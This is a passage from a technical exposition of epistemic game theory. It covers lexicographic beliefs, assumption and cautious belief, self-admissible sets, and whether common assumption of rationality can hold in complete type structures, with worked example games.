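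Under both rankings, L and R tie at the first level. Bob next compares them against D under the first ranking, where R is better, and against M under the second, where L is better. Any other full-support LPS that puts D after both U and M also leads Bob to choose L, because M receives weight at an earlier level than D. Once R is deleted, Ann must rank L above R, which makes U better than M. Once M is also deleted, Stahl requires Bob to rank it below U, as the second ranking already does. Under Brandenburger's weaker requirement, R survives, so Ann can hold R as her primary hypothesis and play M.

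Stahl's requirement has this effect in any two-player game because Bob considers every surviving strategy before any deleted one. If a mixture weakly dominates s against the survivors, it beats s before any deleted strategy can help s. Conversely, at each stage, a strategy that survives iterated admissibility is a best response to a full-support belief over the opponent's remaining strategies. Listing those beliefs from the last stage back to the first gives an LPS that supports the strategy and ranks the opponent's strategies as Stahl requires.

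These rankings refer to rounds of deletion rather than to players' beliefs about each other. Catonini and De Vito replace Brandenburger's rounds with successive orders of weak belief. Asheim and Dufwenberg object that iterated admissibility imposes the stronger ranking without an adequate explanation of how it follows from what the players know about one another. Weak belief cannot provide that explanation, because b₂ weakly believes that Ann is cautious and rational at every order and still ranks D above M.

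## Which strategies follow from common assumption of rationality?

Weak belief lets Bob choose R in Game 1 because it restricts only his primary hypothesis. Brandenburger and colleagues use a stronger notion, *assumption*, which also restricts the hypotheses below it. A player assumes an event if they consider every part of it infinitely more likely than every part of its complement. D is not rational for any of Ann's types. If M is rational for at least one of them and Bob assumes that Ann is rational, he must rank M above D, which makes L his best choice. But if M isn't rational for any of her types, he can still rank D above M and play R. The strategies players may choose therefore depend on which types the structure contains.

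### Assuming an event

In the 2008 paper, the measures in an LPS must not overlap. This means that each one has a set of states to which it gives probability one and the others give probability zero. A full-support LPS (p₁, …, pₙ) assumes an event E if there is a level j such that

- each of p₁, …, pⱼ gives E probability one;
- each of the later measures gives E probability zero;
- every part of E has positive probability at some level.

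With finitely many types, any non-empty subset of E counts as a part, and full support guarantees that each part gets some weight. Assuming E then means that the LPS gives weight to every state in E before any state outside E. Take the event that Ann plays U or M. If Bob ranks U first, M second and D third, the event's probabilities at the three levels are 1, 1 and 0, so he assumes it. If he ranks U first, D second and M third, they are 1, 0 and 1, so he weakly believes the event but does not assume it.

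With infinitely many types, the coverage condition rules out some beliefs that the other conditions allow. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008), in *Supplement to "Admissibility in Games"*, give Bob one type for every number from 0 to 1. L is rational for all these types, C is rational only for type 0, and R is rational for none. Ann's primary hypothesis is that Bob plays L, with his type distributed uniformly over the interval. Her secondary hypothesis is uniform over all combinations of C or R with a type. Bob's rationality therefore has probability one under her primary hypothesis and zero under her secondary hypothesis. But Ann gives no weight to Bob playing C rationally, because only type 0 can do so and a uniform distribution gives any single type probability zero.

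If the definition left out coverage, Ann would count as assuming that Bob is rational, and the theory would predict that he plays L or C and that she may play D. But if Ann accepted this prediction and considered both L and C before R, D would no longer be rational for her.

### A test through preferences

Brandenburger and colleagues also describe assumption in terms of preferences, without mentioning probabilities. An *act* assigns a payoff to every state. Ann prefers act x to act y *conditional on E* if she prefers x to y once both have been altered to pay the same outside E. With a full-support LPS, she assumes E exactly when her preferences satisfy two axioms:

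- *Strict Determination*: if she strictly prefers x to y conditional on E, she strictly prefers x to y overall.
- *Nontriviality*: for every part of E, she has a strict preference between some two acts conditional on that part.

So a player who assumes E can decide based on E, and needs to look outside it only to break ties. Nontriviality ensures that E gives the player some basis for deciding.

Bob's two strategies in Game 1 are acts, since each gives him a payoff for every strategy of Ann's. Conditional on Ann playing U or M, he prefers L, which ties with R against U and does better against M. But if he ranks D above M, he prefers R overall, which violates Strict Determination.

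The ban on overlapping measures is harder to defend. Dekel, Friedenberg and Siniscalchi (2016), in *Lexicographic beliefs and assumption*, point out that someone may be confident that a coin is fair and hold the secondary hypothesis that it is biased towards heads. These hypotheses overlap because both give heads and tails positive probability.

When measures may overlap, requiring E to have probability zero at all later levels is too strict. Suppose there are two states, and a person's primary hypothesis gives the first state probability 1 while the secondary hypothesis gives each state probability ½. If this person strictly prefers x to y conditional on the first state, they also strictly prefer x overall, even though that state has probability ½ at the second level. Dekel and colleagues therefore require only that each later measure, restricted to E, be a linear combination of the earlier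 ones, so that it does not change preferences conditional on E. With this change, all three main theorems of the 2008 paper also hold for overlapping measures.

### Larger events can be harder to assume

Unlike weak belief, assumption is not monotone, because a player may assume an event without assuming another event that contains it. Catonini and De Vito illustrate this for their notion of cautious belief with an example that also applies to assumption. Bob has three strategies, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Ann's primary hypothesis gives s₁ probability 1, and her secondary hypothesis gives s₂ and s₃ probability ½ each.

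| Event | Probability under p₁ | Probability under p₂ | Does Ann assume it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob plays s₁ | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Bob plays s₁ or s₂ | 1 | ½ | No |

Two bets show why. One pays 1 if Bob plays s₂, and the other pays 3 if he plays s₃. Conditional on s₁ or s₂, Ann prefers the bet on s₂. Overall she prefers the bet on s₃, because both bets are worth nothing under p₁, but under p₂ the bet on s₂ is worth 0.5 and the bet on s₃ is worth 1.5. Brandenburger and colleagues find this natural, because Ann has to turn to her secondary hypothesis to take s₂ into account, and this also makes her consider s₃, which may matter to her decision.

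Assumption does satisfy a conjunction rule, meaning that a player who assumes each of several events also assumes that they all hold together. With finitely many states, this holds because each event that Ann assumes consists of all the states covered by the first few levels of her LPS. Any two such events are therefore nested, and the event that both hold is the smaller one.

### The chain of assumptions

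Brandenburger and colleagues build up conditions on both players, starting from rationality, which for them includes full support over strategies and types together.

| Order | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | A1: Ann is rational | B1: Bob is rational |
| **1** | A2: A1 holds, and Ann assumes B1 | B2: B1 holds, and Bob assumes A1 |
| **2** | A3: A2 holds, and Ann assumes B2 | B3: B2 holds, and Bob assumes A2 |

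The chain continues in the same way. *Rationality and m-th order assumption of rationality* holds at a state if both players satisfy the conditions in row m. *Rationality and common assumption of rationality* (RCAR) holds if they satisfy the conditions in every row.

Each condition has to repeat the earlier ones because assumption is not monotone. B2 is a smaller event than B1, so Ann might assume that Bob is both rational and assumes she is rational, yet not assume that he is rational. Brandenburger and colleagues think a good definition of second-order reasoning should include both assumptions.

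The chain avoids Samuelson's problem because a lower-level hypothesis can keep a strategy in consideration without making it likely. In Battigalli's two-by-two game, Ann can have Left as her primary hypothesis and Right as her secondary one. She then has a reason to play Top even though she assumes that Bob is rational.

### Self-admissible sets

To find out which strategies RCAR allows, one could examine every type structure, but there are infinitely many. Brandenburger and colleagues instead characterise these strategies using only the payoffs. Take a set Q of Ann's strategies and a set Q′ of Bob's. Together they form a *self-admissible set* if every strategy s in Q meets three conditions, and every strategy in Q′ meets the corresponding ones:

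- s is admissible in the whole game;
- no mixture of Ann's strategies weakly dominates s when Bob chooses only from Q′;
- if some mixture of Ann's strategies always gives her the same payoff as s, whatever Bob plays, then every strategy in that mixture belongs to Q.

The first two conditions for a self-admissible set resemble those for a weak best-response set, but they also require that strategies not be weakly dominated against the opposing set. Every self-admissible set is therefore a weak best-response set, and all its strategies are permissible.

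Non-empty self-admissible sets, unlike Samuelson's consistent pairs, exist in every finite game, because the iteratively admissible strategies always form one. In the game where Samuelson found no consistent pair, {T} and {L} together form a self-admissible set. Ann must still take R into account, but she can regard it as infinitely less likely than L, and then only T is optimal for her.

The need for the condition on mixtures is less obvious. Brandenburger and colleagues explain it with a game in which Ann's strategy U is equivalent to an equal mixture of N and D. These payoffs fit their argument:

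| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **N** | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **M** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

{U} with {L, R} meets both admissibility conditions because U, L and R are all admissible, and L and R tie against U. But Ann cannot play U under RCAR.

1. Suppose U is rational for one of Ann's types. Since U's payoff is always the average of those from N and D, that type can be no worse off with N or D, so both are rational for it as well.
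2. M is strictly dominated, so it is rational for none of Ann's types. If Bob assumes that she is rational, he considers U, N and D before M. R does as well as L against U and N and better against D, so he plays R.
3. If Ann assumes that Bob is rational and assumes she is rational, her primary hypothesis is that he plays R. She then plays D, which gives her 2, and not U, which gives her 1.

The condition on mixtures excludes {U} with {L, R} because a set that contains U must also contain N and D. Adding N and D doesn't produce a self-admissible set either, because R weakly dominates L against U, N and D. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, in *Fixed Points in Epistemic Game Theory*, restate the condition in terms of beliefs, requiring every strategy in the set to be a best response to some full-support belief whose other best responses are also in the set.

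### From RCAR to self-admissible sets and back

Theorem 8.1 of the 2008 paper states that, in any type structure, the strategies players can choose under RCAR form a self-admissible set. It also states the converse, that for every self-admissible set there is a type structure in which RCAR allows exactly the strategies in that set.

For the first part, suppose RCAR holds when Ann plays s and has type t. She assumes B1, B2 and every later condition on Bob, so by the conjunction rule she also assumes their conjunction. Let Q′ be the set of strategies Bob can play when all these conditions hold. Then, for some j, each of the first j levels of Ann's LPS gives the conjunction probability one, and every strategy in Q′ has positive probability in at least one of those levels.

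Since s is lexicographically best under the whole LPS, it is also lexicographically best under the first j levels. Combining all the levels into one belief, as described earlier, gives a full-support belief to which s is a best response, so s is admissible in the whole game. Combining only the first j levels gives a belief with positive probability on exactly the strategies in Q′, so s is also admissible against Q′.

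That leaves mixtures. If r belongs to a mixture equivalent to s, then r is also optimal for type t. What Ann assumes depends on her type and not on her strategy, so r combined with t satisfies the whole chain too, and RCAR allows r as well as s. (If RCAR holds at no state, the theorem still applies, because the empty set counts as self-admissible.)

For the converse, Brandenburger and colleagues start with a self-admissible set, Q with Q′, and give each player one type for every strategy in that player's set. They also add one type per player without full support, which the construction needs in order to leave some irrational pairs for every strategy. By the admissibility conditions, each s in Q is a best response to some belief ν over exactly the strategies in Q′, and to some full-support belief λ over all of Bob's strategies. The type for s then has two hypotheses:

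- The primary hypothesis has the probabilities of ν over strategies, and spreads them over all the strategy–type pairs in which Bob is rational.
- The secondary hypothesis has the probabilities of λ, and spreads them over all the other pairs.

Because s is a best response at both levels, it is rational for this type. λ is chosen so that its only best responses are s and strategies in a mixture equivalent to s, and the condition on mixtures ensures that all of these are in Q. Ann's types can therefore rationally play exactly the strategies in Q, and Bob's types exactly those in Q′.

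Every type with full support in this structure assumes that the other player is rational, because its primary hypothesis covers all the rational pairs and its secondary hypothesis covers only irrational ones. Therefore A2 = A1 and B2 = B1. By induction, the later conditions remove nothing, so RCAR allows exactly Q and Q′.

### One game with three answers

A game can have several self-admissible sets. Catonini and De Vito illustrate this with a version of the outside-option game. As in Hammond's version, Ann can stay away or enter a second stage, but in this version she and Bob prefer different outcomes in the second stage.

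| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Away** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Up** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Iterated admissibility removes Down, then Right, then Away, leaving Up and Left. {Up} with {Left} is one of the game's three non-empty self-admissible sets. The other two, {Away} with {Right} and {Away} with {Left, Right}, are not contained in the iteratively admissible set, and the first shares no strategy with it.

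Right is weakly dominated against {Away, Up}, because Left ties with it against Away and does better against Up. If Ann's set contains only Away, Left no longer weakly dominates Right. Strict dominance always persists when the opponent's set shrinks, so Pearce's *best-response sets*, the analogue for rationality and common belief in rationality, always lie within the set that survives iterated strict dominance.

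A structure with one type per player is enough to produce Away and Right. It follows the pattern of one that Brandenburger and colleagues use for a similar game.

| Type | Primary | Secondary | Third | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann's a** | Right, b | Left, b | | Away |
| **Bob's b** | Away, a | Down, a | Up, a | Right |

The only rational pairs are Away with a and Right with b. Each type ranks the other player's rational pair first, so each assumes that the other is rational, and RCAR holds when a plays Away and b plays Right. Bob considers Down before Up even though Away strictly dominates Down. He can do so because Up and Down are both irrational for Ann's only type.

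We can add a second type for Ann, a′, whose primary hypothesis is that Bob plays Left and whose secondary hypothesis is that he plays Right. Up is rational for a′. To assume that Ann is rational, Bob must now consider both Away with a and Up with a′ before any pair that includes Down. For example, his type might rank Up with a′ first, Away with a second, and the other four pairs together in third place. Left does as well as Right against Away and better against Up, so Bob plays Left. RCAR then holds only when a′ plays Up and Bob plays Left, which is the iteratively admissible outcome. Adding a type could not require Bob to consider Down early in the same way, because no belief makes Down rational.

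### Small type structures as contexts

The two structures give different answers because none of Ann's types in the first expects Left. Brandenburger and colleagues interpret a small type structure as the *context* in which people play the game. The players' earlier experiences may have limited what they could believe and what each thinks the other could believe. Catonini and De Vito mention history and social conventions as possible sources of these limits. They describe a small structure as making certain facts about beliefs transparent to the players.

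For instance, in a community where people in Bob's position have always insisted on Right, and everyone knows it, nobody would expect Left, so nobody could have a good reason to enter and play Up. If Ann entered anyway, Bob could treat it as a mistake and expect Down as readily as Up. In a community where some people do expect Left, he has to consider that Ann may be one of them. The context restricts only what players believe, but in this game it changes what they do and changes Ann's payoff by 1.

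RCAR on its own therefore supports a fairly weak prediction, that the players choose from one of the game's self-admissible sets. To say which set, an analyst has to know something about the context or argue that there is none. *Self-admissible sets* (Brandenburger and Friedenberg, 2010) studies these sets in several well-known games, including the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, and characterises them for games of perfect information, where players observe all earlier moves.

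### Complete type structures

A game without a context needs a type structure that includes every relevant belief. For LPSs, Brandenburger and colleagues call a structure *complete* if every full-support LPS over the other player's strategies and types belongs to some type, and at least one type has an LPS without full support. Any complete structure for the outside-option game includes types of Ann that expect Left.

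Such a structure exists for every finite game. It must be infinite, because even a finite set of strategy–type pairs has infinitely many full-support LPSs. Brandenburger and colleagues construct one with infinite sequences of natural numbers as types. A standard theorem guarantees a continuous map from these sequences onto a space that contains every LPS over the other player's strategies and types.

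In any complete structure, the strategies consistent with rationality and m-th order assumption of rationality are exactly those that survive m + 1 rounds of iterated admissibility (Theorem 9.1).

| Condition | Ann's strategies | Bob's strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality | U, M | L, R |
| First-order assumption | U, M | L |
| Second-order assumption | U | L |

Rationality excludes only D. Some of Ann's types in the structure expect R, and M is rational for some of them. At the first order, Bob must consider M before D, so he plays L. Ann may still expect R at this order, because R is a rational choice for Bob and she assumes only that he is rational. At the second order, she also assumes that he assumes she is rational, so her primary hypothesis is L and she no longer plays M.

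R can survive in a smaller type structure. If all of Ann's types expect L, then M is not rational for any of them, so Bob may rank D above M. This is why {U} × {L, R} is a self-admissible set of Game 1.

### Why each order adds one round

The proof is by induction on m, and its first step shows that rationality alone corresponds to one round of elimination. A strategy that is rational for some type is admissible because that type's belief has full support. In the other direction, an admissible strategy is a best response to some full-support belief over Bob's strategies. Spreading the probability of each strategy over all his types gives a full-support belief over strategy-type pairs, and by completeness one of Ann's types holds that belief.

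Suppose the theorem holds for every order below m. If Ann meets the conditions for order m, she assumes that Bob meets those for order m − 1. By the induction hypothesis, the strategies he can play in that event are exactly those that survive m rounds. The first levels of Ann's LPS cover all of these strategies and no others. Her strategy is best under these levels, so it is admissible against Bob's surviving strategies and survives round m + 1.

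Proving the other direction requires a type for every strategy s that survives m + 1 rounds. As in Stahl's lexicographic rationalizability, s is best under a list of beliefs (νₘ, …, ν₀), where νᵢ gives positive probability to exactly those of Bob's strategies that survive i rounds.

Each of Bob's strategies must then be paired with types. The primary hypothesis νₘ uses only pairs that satisfy condition Bm. The next uses pairs that satisfy B(m − 1) but not Bm, and so on until the last, which uses pairs in which Bob is irrational. This LPS covers all of Bm before anything outside it, then the rest of B(m − 1), and so on. A type with this LPS therefore assumes every condition from B1 to Bm, and completeness again guarantees that such a type exists.

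This construction works only if every strategy that survives i rounds also occurs in a pair that satisfies Bi but fails the next condition. Brandenburger and colleagues prove that such pairs exist by adding a primary hypothesis to a type that satisfies Bi. The new hypothesis gives Ann's strategies the same probabilities as the old one, but pairs them with types that reason one step less. Bob's choice remains optimal and he still assumes what he assumed at earlier orders, but he no longer assumes the next condition on Ann.

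Stahl took this ranking as a premise, but here it follows from what the players assume about each other. Brandenburger and colleagues say they wanted it to be "an output, not an input" of their analysis. In Game 1, once Bob's assumptions reach high enough orders, he ranks U first, M second and D third. He ranks M above D because a rational Ann might play M if she has not reasoned far enough to reject it, but she would never play D. This partly answers Asheim and Dufwenberg's complaint that Bob ranks M above D only because of the order in which the procedure deletes them. But it requires Bob to consider every strategy that a rational Ann might play before any that only an irrational Ann would play, and one could reasonably doubt that a cautious player must think this way.

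Iterated admissibility ends after finitely many rounds in every finite game, so some finite order of assumption always yields the iteratively admissible strategies. The required order varies from game to game. Brandenburger and colleagues wanted a single condition for all finite games. RCAR is the natural candidate, but they prove that in some complete structures no state satisfies it.

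## Can common assumption of rationality ever hold in full?

Brandenburger and colleagues ran into the difficulty in the structure they had built to show that complete type structures exist. That structure is *continuous*, meaning that nearby types hold nearby full-support LPSs. According to Theorem 10.1 of the 2008 paper, no state satisfies RCAR if a type structure is both complete and continuous and at least one player is not *indifferent*. A player is indifferent if their choice never affects their own payoff, whatever the other player does.

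### How the list runs out

An LPS is a finite list of measures, and the infinite chain of assumptions eventually exhausts it. Under RCAR, Ann must assume each of the conditions on Bob, B1, B2, B3 and so on, and each of these events lies inside the one before. Say that she assumes an event *at level j* if pⱼ is the last measure to give it probability one. Each part of the event must then get positive probability from at least one of the first j measures. In an infinite structure, a part is the event's nonempty overlap with an open set, which is a set that contains all the points near enough to any of its points. The region these measures cover is therefore the event's *closure*, which is the event together with all the points it comes arbitrarily close to.

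So if Ann assumes two events at the same level, they have the same closure. If each event's closure is strictly smaller than that of the event before it, she must assume each event at an earlier level than the previous one. Suppose her LPS has three measures.

| Event | Latest level at which Ann can assume it |
|---|---|
| All of Bob's strategy–type pairs | 3 |
| B1 | 2 |
| B2 | 1 |
| B3 | none |

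A fourth measure would accommodate B3 but not B4. For every order, there are types that reach it, but no type reaches all of them. Brandenburger and colleagues conclude that, in a certain sense, players cannot "reason all the way". In a finite type structure, the events can shrink only finitely many times, which is why RCAR could hold in the small structures for the outside-option game.

Continuity makes the closures shrink. Suppose Ann's strategy r is worse for her than s when Bob plays L. Completeness gives her a type whose primary hypothesis is that Bob plays L, and r is irrational for that type. By continuity, all types close enough to it also give L nearly all the probability in their primary hypotheses, so r is irrational for them too. The pair of r and the original type therefore lies in an open region that contains no rational pairs, so it is outside the closure of A1.

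Later orders work in a similar way, using the types from the finite-order proof whose primary hypothesis has Bob reasoning one step less. This hypothesis gives some probability to a pair outside the closure of the event that Ann would have to assume next. Nearby types do the same, so none of them assumes that event. (If only one player's choices affect that player's own payoff, the argument guarantees a smaller closure only at every second order, but the list still runs out.)

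Infinite lists would probably not help. Brandenburger and colleagues suspect that the obstacle is having a primary hypothesis, because a list with a first entry leaves only finitely many places ahead of any given level. They don't know whether the theorem would still hold for lists without a first entry. Keisler and Lee (2023), in *Common Assumption of Rationality*, report that Lee found a way round it in 2016 by using hierarchies of beliefs that no lexicographic type structure can represent.

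In the supplement to the 2008 paper, Brandenburger and colleagues explain the problem in terms of what Ann might learn. For example, she might believe that a number between 0 and 1 is at most ½, at most ¼, at most ⅛ and so on, and keep believing each of these as long as it is consistent with her information. If she learns that the number is not 0, her information is still consistent with each belief, so she must keep them all, even though together they imply that the number is 0.

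If Ann assumes an event, she must believe it in this way whatever open set she learns, so she faces this kind of case. Such cases do not arise in Battigalli and Siniscalchi's 2002 theory of games with several moves, because players learn only which moves the others have made. Common *strong belief* in rationality, the counterpart of RCAR in that theory, is therefore possible in a complete structure.

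### A result for each game

Theorem 10.1 does not affect the result for finite orders, but the order required can be high. In the traveller's dilemma, a game by Kaushik Basu, Ann and Bob each name a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If they name the same amount, both receive it. Otherwise, the player who named the lower amount receives that amount plus $2, and the other receives the lower amount minus $2.

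Naming 99 weakly dominates naming 100. No other number is weakly dominated, because each is the only best response to the number just above it. Once 100 is eliminated, 98 weakly dominates 99, and so on down. Iterated admissibility takes 98 rounds to reach 2, so an analyst needs 97th-order assumption of rationality to predict that both players name 2. If the numbers went up to 1,000, the analyst would need a higher order.

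An analyst can therefore justify iterated admissibility in any particular finite game, but must first count the rounds of elimination, which RCAR would have made unnecessary. Brandenburger and colleagues add that an infinite game might need RCAR in full, so the theorem may limit what this approach can do there.

### Complete structures without continuity

Brandenburger and colleagues used continuity in their proof but did not know whether the theorem holds without it. In a preprint dated January 2009, Keisler showed that it does not, and Lee (2009) proved the same result independently in *Epistemic Foundations of Iterated Admissibility*. In their joint paper, Keisler and Lee show that every finite game has a complete structure in which some states satisfy RCAR. They also show that in any such structure, the strategies players can choose at those states are exactly the iteratively admissible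 ones.

The counting argument still applies to these structures. If a type with finitely many measures assumes infinitely many events, it must assume all the events from some order onwards at the same level, so those events have the same closure. The events keep shrinking, because a complete structure always contains types that reason a certain number of steps and no further, but what each further order removes doesn't change the closure.

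For example, removing ½, then ⅓, then ¼ and so on from the numbers between 0 and 1 gives a sequence of ever smaller sets with the same closure, and a person with a single uniform distribution assumes every one of them. No finite list of distributions could do this for the sets of numbers up to ½, up to ¼, up to ⅛ and so on, because each has a different closure.

The pairs that contain a given strategy of Bob's form an open set, so two events with the same closure contain the same strategies. Since the closures are equal here, RCAR allows the same strategies as any sufficiently high finite order, and these are the iteratively admissible ones.

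To build such a structure, Keisler and Lee first decide which strategy–type pairs will satisfy each order, and arrange them so that the closures eventually stop shrinking. They group the types by which strategies should be best for them and how many orders they should satisfy, and sort the LPSs into corresponding groups. A theorem about measurable sets then lets them match each group of types one-to-one with its group of LPSs. This matching need not preserve distance, so two neighbouring types may hold completely different beliefs.

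The construction depends on the game's payoffs, so it still doesn't provide the single condition that Brandenburger and colleagues wanted. Keisler and Lee (2011), in an earlier version of *Common Assumption of Rationality*, embedded complete structures for different games in one larger structure and obtained iterated admissibility in every game from a generalised form of RCAR. In the 2023 version, they leave open whether one complete structure could admit RCAR for all games with the same strategy sets. They point out that the chain of reasoning is the same in every game even if the structures differ.

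### Caution about types

Keisler and Lee start with a complete structure that admits RCAR and count additional sets of types as open until the structure becomes continuous. Every type keeps its LPS, and the hierarchies of beliefs stay the same, but Theorem 10.1 now applies and RCAR is impossible. This casts doubt on how some readers interpreted the theorem, which was that complete continuous structures contain too many hierarchies of beliefs for RCAR to hold.

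The extra open sets matter because a cautious player has to consider each of them. Suppose Bob has one type for each number from 0 to 1 and a single strategy, and Ann spreads her probability uniformly over his types. She has full support because every interval of types has positive probability. If the single type ½ also counts as an open set, she no longer has full support, since she gives that type probability zero. Keisler and Lee therefore say that the structure with more open sets requires a greater degree of caution. If a complete structure is continuous and neither player is indifferent, adding more open sets never makes RCAR possible.

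More open sets mean fewer states at first, because fewer pairs count as rational. This need not hold at later orders, because assumption is not monotone, and a smaller event can be easier to assume. Keisler and Lee prove that if two complete structures differ only in their open sets and disagree at some order, then at every later order each includes states that the other excludes.

The topology of types determines whether any state satisfies the whole chain, but it doesn't change which strategies the theory predicts. All complete structures give the same strategies at every finite order, and those that admit RCAR all give the iteratively admissible ones. The topology would matter for bets on Bob's type. If the type ½ counts as an open set, a rational Ann must strictly prefer having a free ticket that pays if Bob is exactly that type to having none. If it doesn't, she may be indifferent. The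 game contains no such tickets, since its payoffs depend only on strategies.

With ordinary probabilities, by contrast, rearranging the open sets doesn't affect common belief in rationality, as long as the measurable sets stay the same. Lee concluded in 2009 that the economic meaning of "nearness" between types needed more scrutiny. Keisler and Lee now suggest treating the open sets as a basic part of the model that specifies how cautious players must be, not how similar types are. This is coherent, but the modeller then needs a reason to choose one degree of caution over another, and the hierarchies of beliefs cannot provide one because they are the same in both structures.

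### Allowing hypotheses to overlap

The ban on overlapping measures might also seem responsible for the impossibility. Dekel and colleagues explain that it causes trouble even at finite orders. Ann's measures over strategy–type pairs may be separate while the probabilities they imply for strategies alone overlap. For instance, her primary hypothesis may be that Bob plays L and is of type b₁, and her secondary one that he is of type b₂ and equally likely to play L or R. The finite-order theorem relies on such beliefs, so Brandenburger and colleagues needed overlap in beliefs about strategies but forbade it in beliefs about strategies and types together.

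Dekel and colleagues remove this tension by letting a complete structure include every full-support LPS, overlapping or not. The extra beliefs could have changed the predictions in either direction, because they can make more strategies rational, but a larger set of rational pairs may be harder to assume. The finite-order theorem still holds unchanged.

They also consider a weaker idea of assumption. In a finite setting, a player whose beliefs have full support assumes an event in this sense if she prefers one act to another whenever the first weakly dominates the second within the event. This is equivalent to the original definition when there is no overlap, but not when there is, as Bob's beliefs below show.

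| | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities** | U ½, M ½ | D 1 | M 1 |
| **Bet that pays 1 on M** | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| **Bet that pays 1 on U or D** | ½ | 1 | 0 |

Conditional on Ann playing U or M, Bob prefers the bet on M, because the two bets tie under p₁ and p₂ and the bet on M is better under p₃. Overall, he prefers the other bet because of p₂, so he does not assume the event in the original sense. He does assume it in the weaker sense, because any act that weakly dominates another on U and M is already better under p₁.

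For infinite spaces, Dekel and colleagues develop two versions of the weaker idea, one based on the player's preferences and the other on open sets. Both remove an awkward restriction but make the test for assumption more complicated. Both also keep the requirement to consider every open part of the event, and RCAR is still impossible in a complete continuous structure, as under the original definition.

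### Covering only what affects payoffs

A more effective change is to reduce the number of parts that a player must cover. Keisler and Lee describe how Yang did this in 2015 with *weak assumption*, in a model that closely resembles one Catonini and De Vito presented in 2014. The relevant parts of an event are now its overlaps with *strategy cylinders*, which combine some of Bob's strategies with all of his types. To weakly assume that Bob is rational, Ann must consider his rationally playing each strategy that he could rationally play infinitely more likely than his being irrational. She need not cover all the types for which that strategy is rational.

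In the supplement's example, L is rational for all of Bob's types, while C is rational only for type 0. Ann must still give some probability to the pair of C and type 0, because otherwise she would overlook a rational strategy. For L, she can give probability to only a few types and ignore the rest. Since Bob has finitely many strategies, the set of strategies that satisfy each order can shrink only finitely many times. After that, Ann no longer needs a new level just because the types that play those strategies become rarer.

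As a result, rationality and common weak assumption of rationality can hold in a structure that is both complete and continuous, and they yield exactly the iteratively admissible strategies. One structure also works for all games with the same strategy sets, which comes closer to the uniform condition that Brandenburger and colleagues were looking for.

Weak assumption is a less general idea of belief than assumption. Assumption is defined for any decision problem with open sets, whereas weak assumption requires separating strategies, which affect payoffs, from types, which do not. Ann can also weakly assume that Bob is rational while giving no probability to large groups of his rational types. These limitations seem minor for a theory of what she will play, because her payoff depends on Bob's type only through the strategy he chooses. Catonini and De Vito's later notion, cautious belief,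 is weaker still.

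## Can caution itself be commonly believed?

Weak assumption allows common reasoning about rationality in a complete and continuous structure, but in some games it yields iterated admissibility only if players can doubt each other's caution. Brandenburger and colleagues built the same doubt into their original theory. They argue that it belongs there because, if Ann considers everything possible, she should also consider it possible that Bob does not. Catonini and De Vito show that, with a different notion of belief, iterated admissibility follows even when everyone is certain that everyone is cautious.

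### Why assumption needs incautious types

Brandenburger and colleagues explain the role of incautious types with a game that Battigalli gave them. The table shows Ann's payoffs only.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **M** | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **D** | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Bob gets 0 from L and 1 from C or R, whatever Ann does. Iterated admissibility deletes L because it is strictly dominated, and then stops. Against C and R, D gives Ann the same payoff as tossing a fair coin between U and M, so nothing weakly dominates D.

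D is a hedge, and it can be strictly best for Ann only if she gives L some weight. If she gives L none, D is worth 2, U is worth four times the probability of C, and M is worth four times the probability of R. D is then optimal only if C and R are equally likely, in which case all three strategies tie. With probabilities of 0.2 for L, 0.3 for C and 0.5 for R, D is worth 2.2, while U and M are worth 2 each.

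Suppose that every type has full support and Ann assumes that Bob is rational. C and R are optimal for all of Bob's types and L is optimal for none, so he is rational exactly when he plays C or R. Ann's earlier measures must therefore give all their probability to C and R, and her later ones must give all theirs to L. D can be optimal only if each earlier measure gives C and R equal probability, in which case her three strategies tie. The next measure breaks the tie in favor of U, which gives her 4 against L, while D gives 3 and M gives 0. Ann therefore never plays D, even though D survives every round of iterated admissibility.

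An incautious type of Bob makes D possible again. Let b have full support, and let b* rule something out. Brandenburger and colleagues count a player as rational only if the player's type has full support, so Bob is irrational whenever his type is b*, even if he plays C or R. Ann can now hold these two hypotheses:

- The primary hypothesis gives probability ½ each to C with b and R with b.
- The secondary hypothesis gives 0.2 to L, divided between the two types, 0.3 to C with b* and 0.5 to R with b*.

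She assumes that Bob is rational, because her primary hypothesis covers all his rational pairs and her secondary one covers only irrational pairs. Her strategies tie under the primary hypothesis, and D does best under the secondary one, with an expected payoff of 2.2.

The proofs of all three main theorems in the 2008 paper use a type like b*, for which every strategy is irrational. If all types had full support, the strategies played under RCAR would still form a self-admissible set. In this game, for example, they could be U and M with C and R. But some self-admissible sets could no longer arise, and Brandenburger and colleagues left open which ones would remain.

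The role of b* here is odd. Bob's payoff doesn't depend on Ann's choice, so his caution doesn't affect whether he plays C or R. Ann's payoff doesn't depend on his type either. Yet she can play D only if she thinks Bob might have overlooked something. Under the 2008 definition, a type of Bob lacks full support even if it ignores none of her strategies and only one of her types.

Allowing measures to overlap doesn't solve the problem. Dekel and colleagues' version of assumption requires each later measure to be a linear combination of the earlier ones within the assumed event. If the earlier measures split evenly between C and R, the later ones must give C and R equal weight too. When L has probability λ and the rest is split evenly, U is worth 2 + 2λ and D is worth 2 + λ, so Ann still plays U.

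### Cautious belief

Catonini and De Vito require a cautious player to consider all the others' strategies, but not all their types. They replace assumption with *cautious belief*. A player with an LPS (p₁, …, pₙ) cautiously believes an event E if there is a level m such that

- each of p₁, …, pₘ gives E probability one;
- every strategy of the others that is consistent with E has positive probability, jointly with E, under at least one of p₁, …, pₘ.

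The later measures are unrestricted, so they can put weight on E again and give its parts new relative weights. Both assumption and weak assumption rule this out.

| Notion | What the player considers before the event's complement | What later measures may do within the event |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak belief** | At least some part of the event | Anything |
| **Cautious belief** | Every strategy consistent with the event | Anything |
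| **Weak assumption** | Every strategy consistent with the event | Nothing that changes preferences conditional on it |
| **Assumption** | Every open part of the event | Nothing that changes preferences conditional on it |

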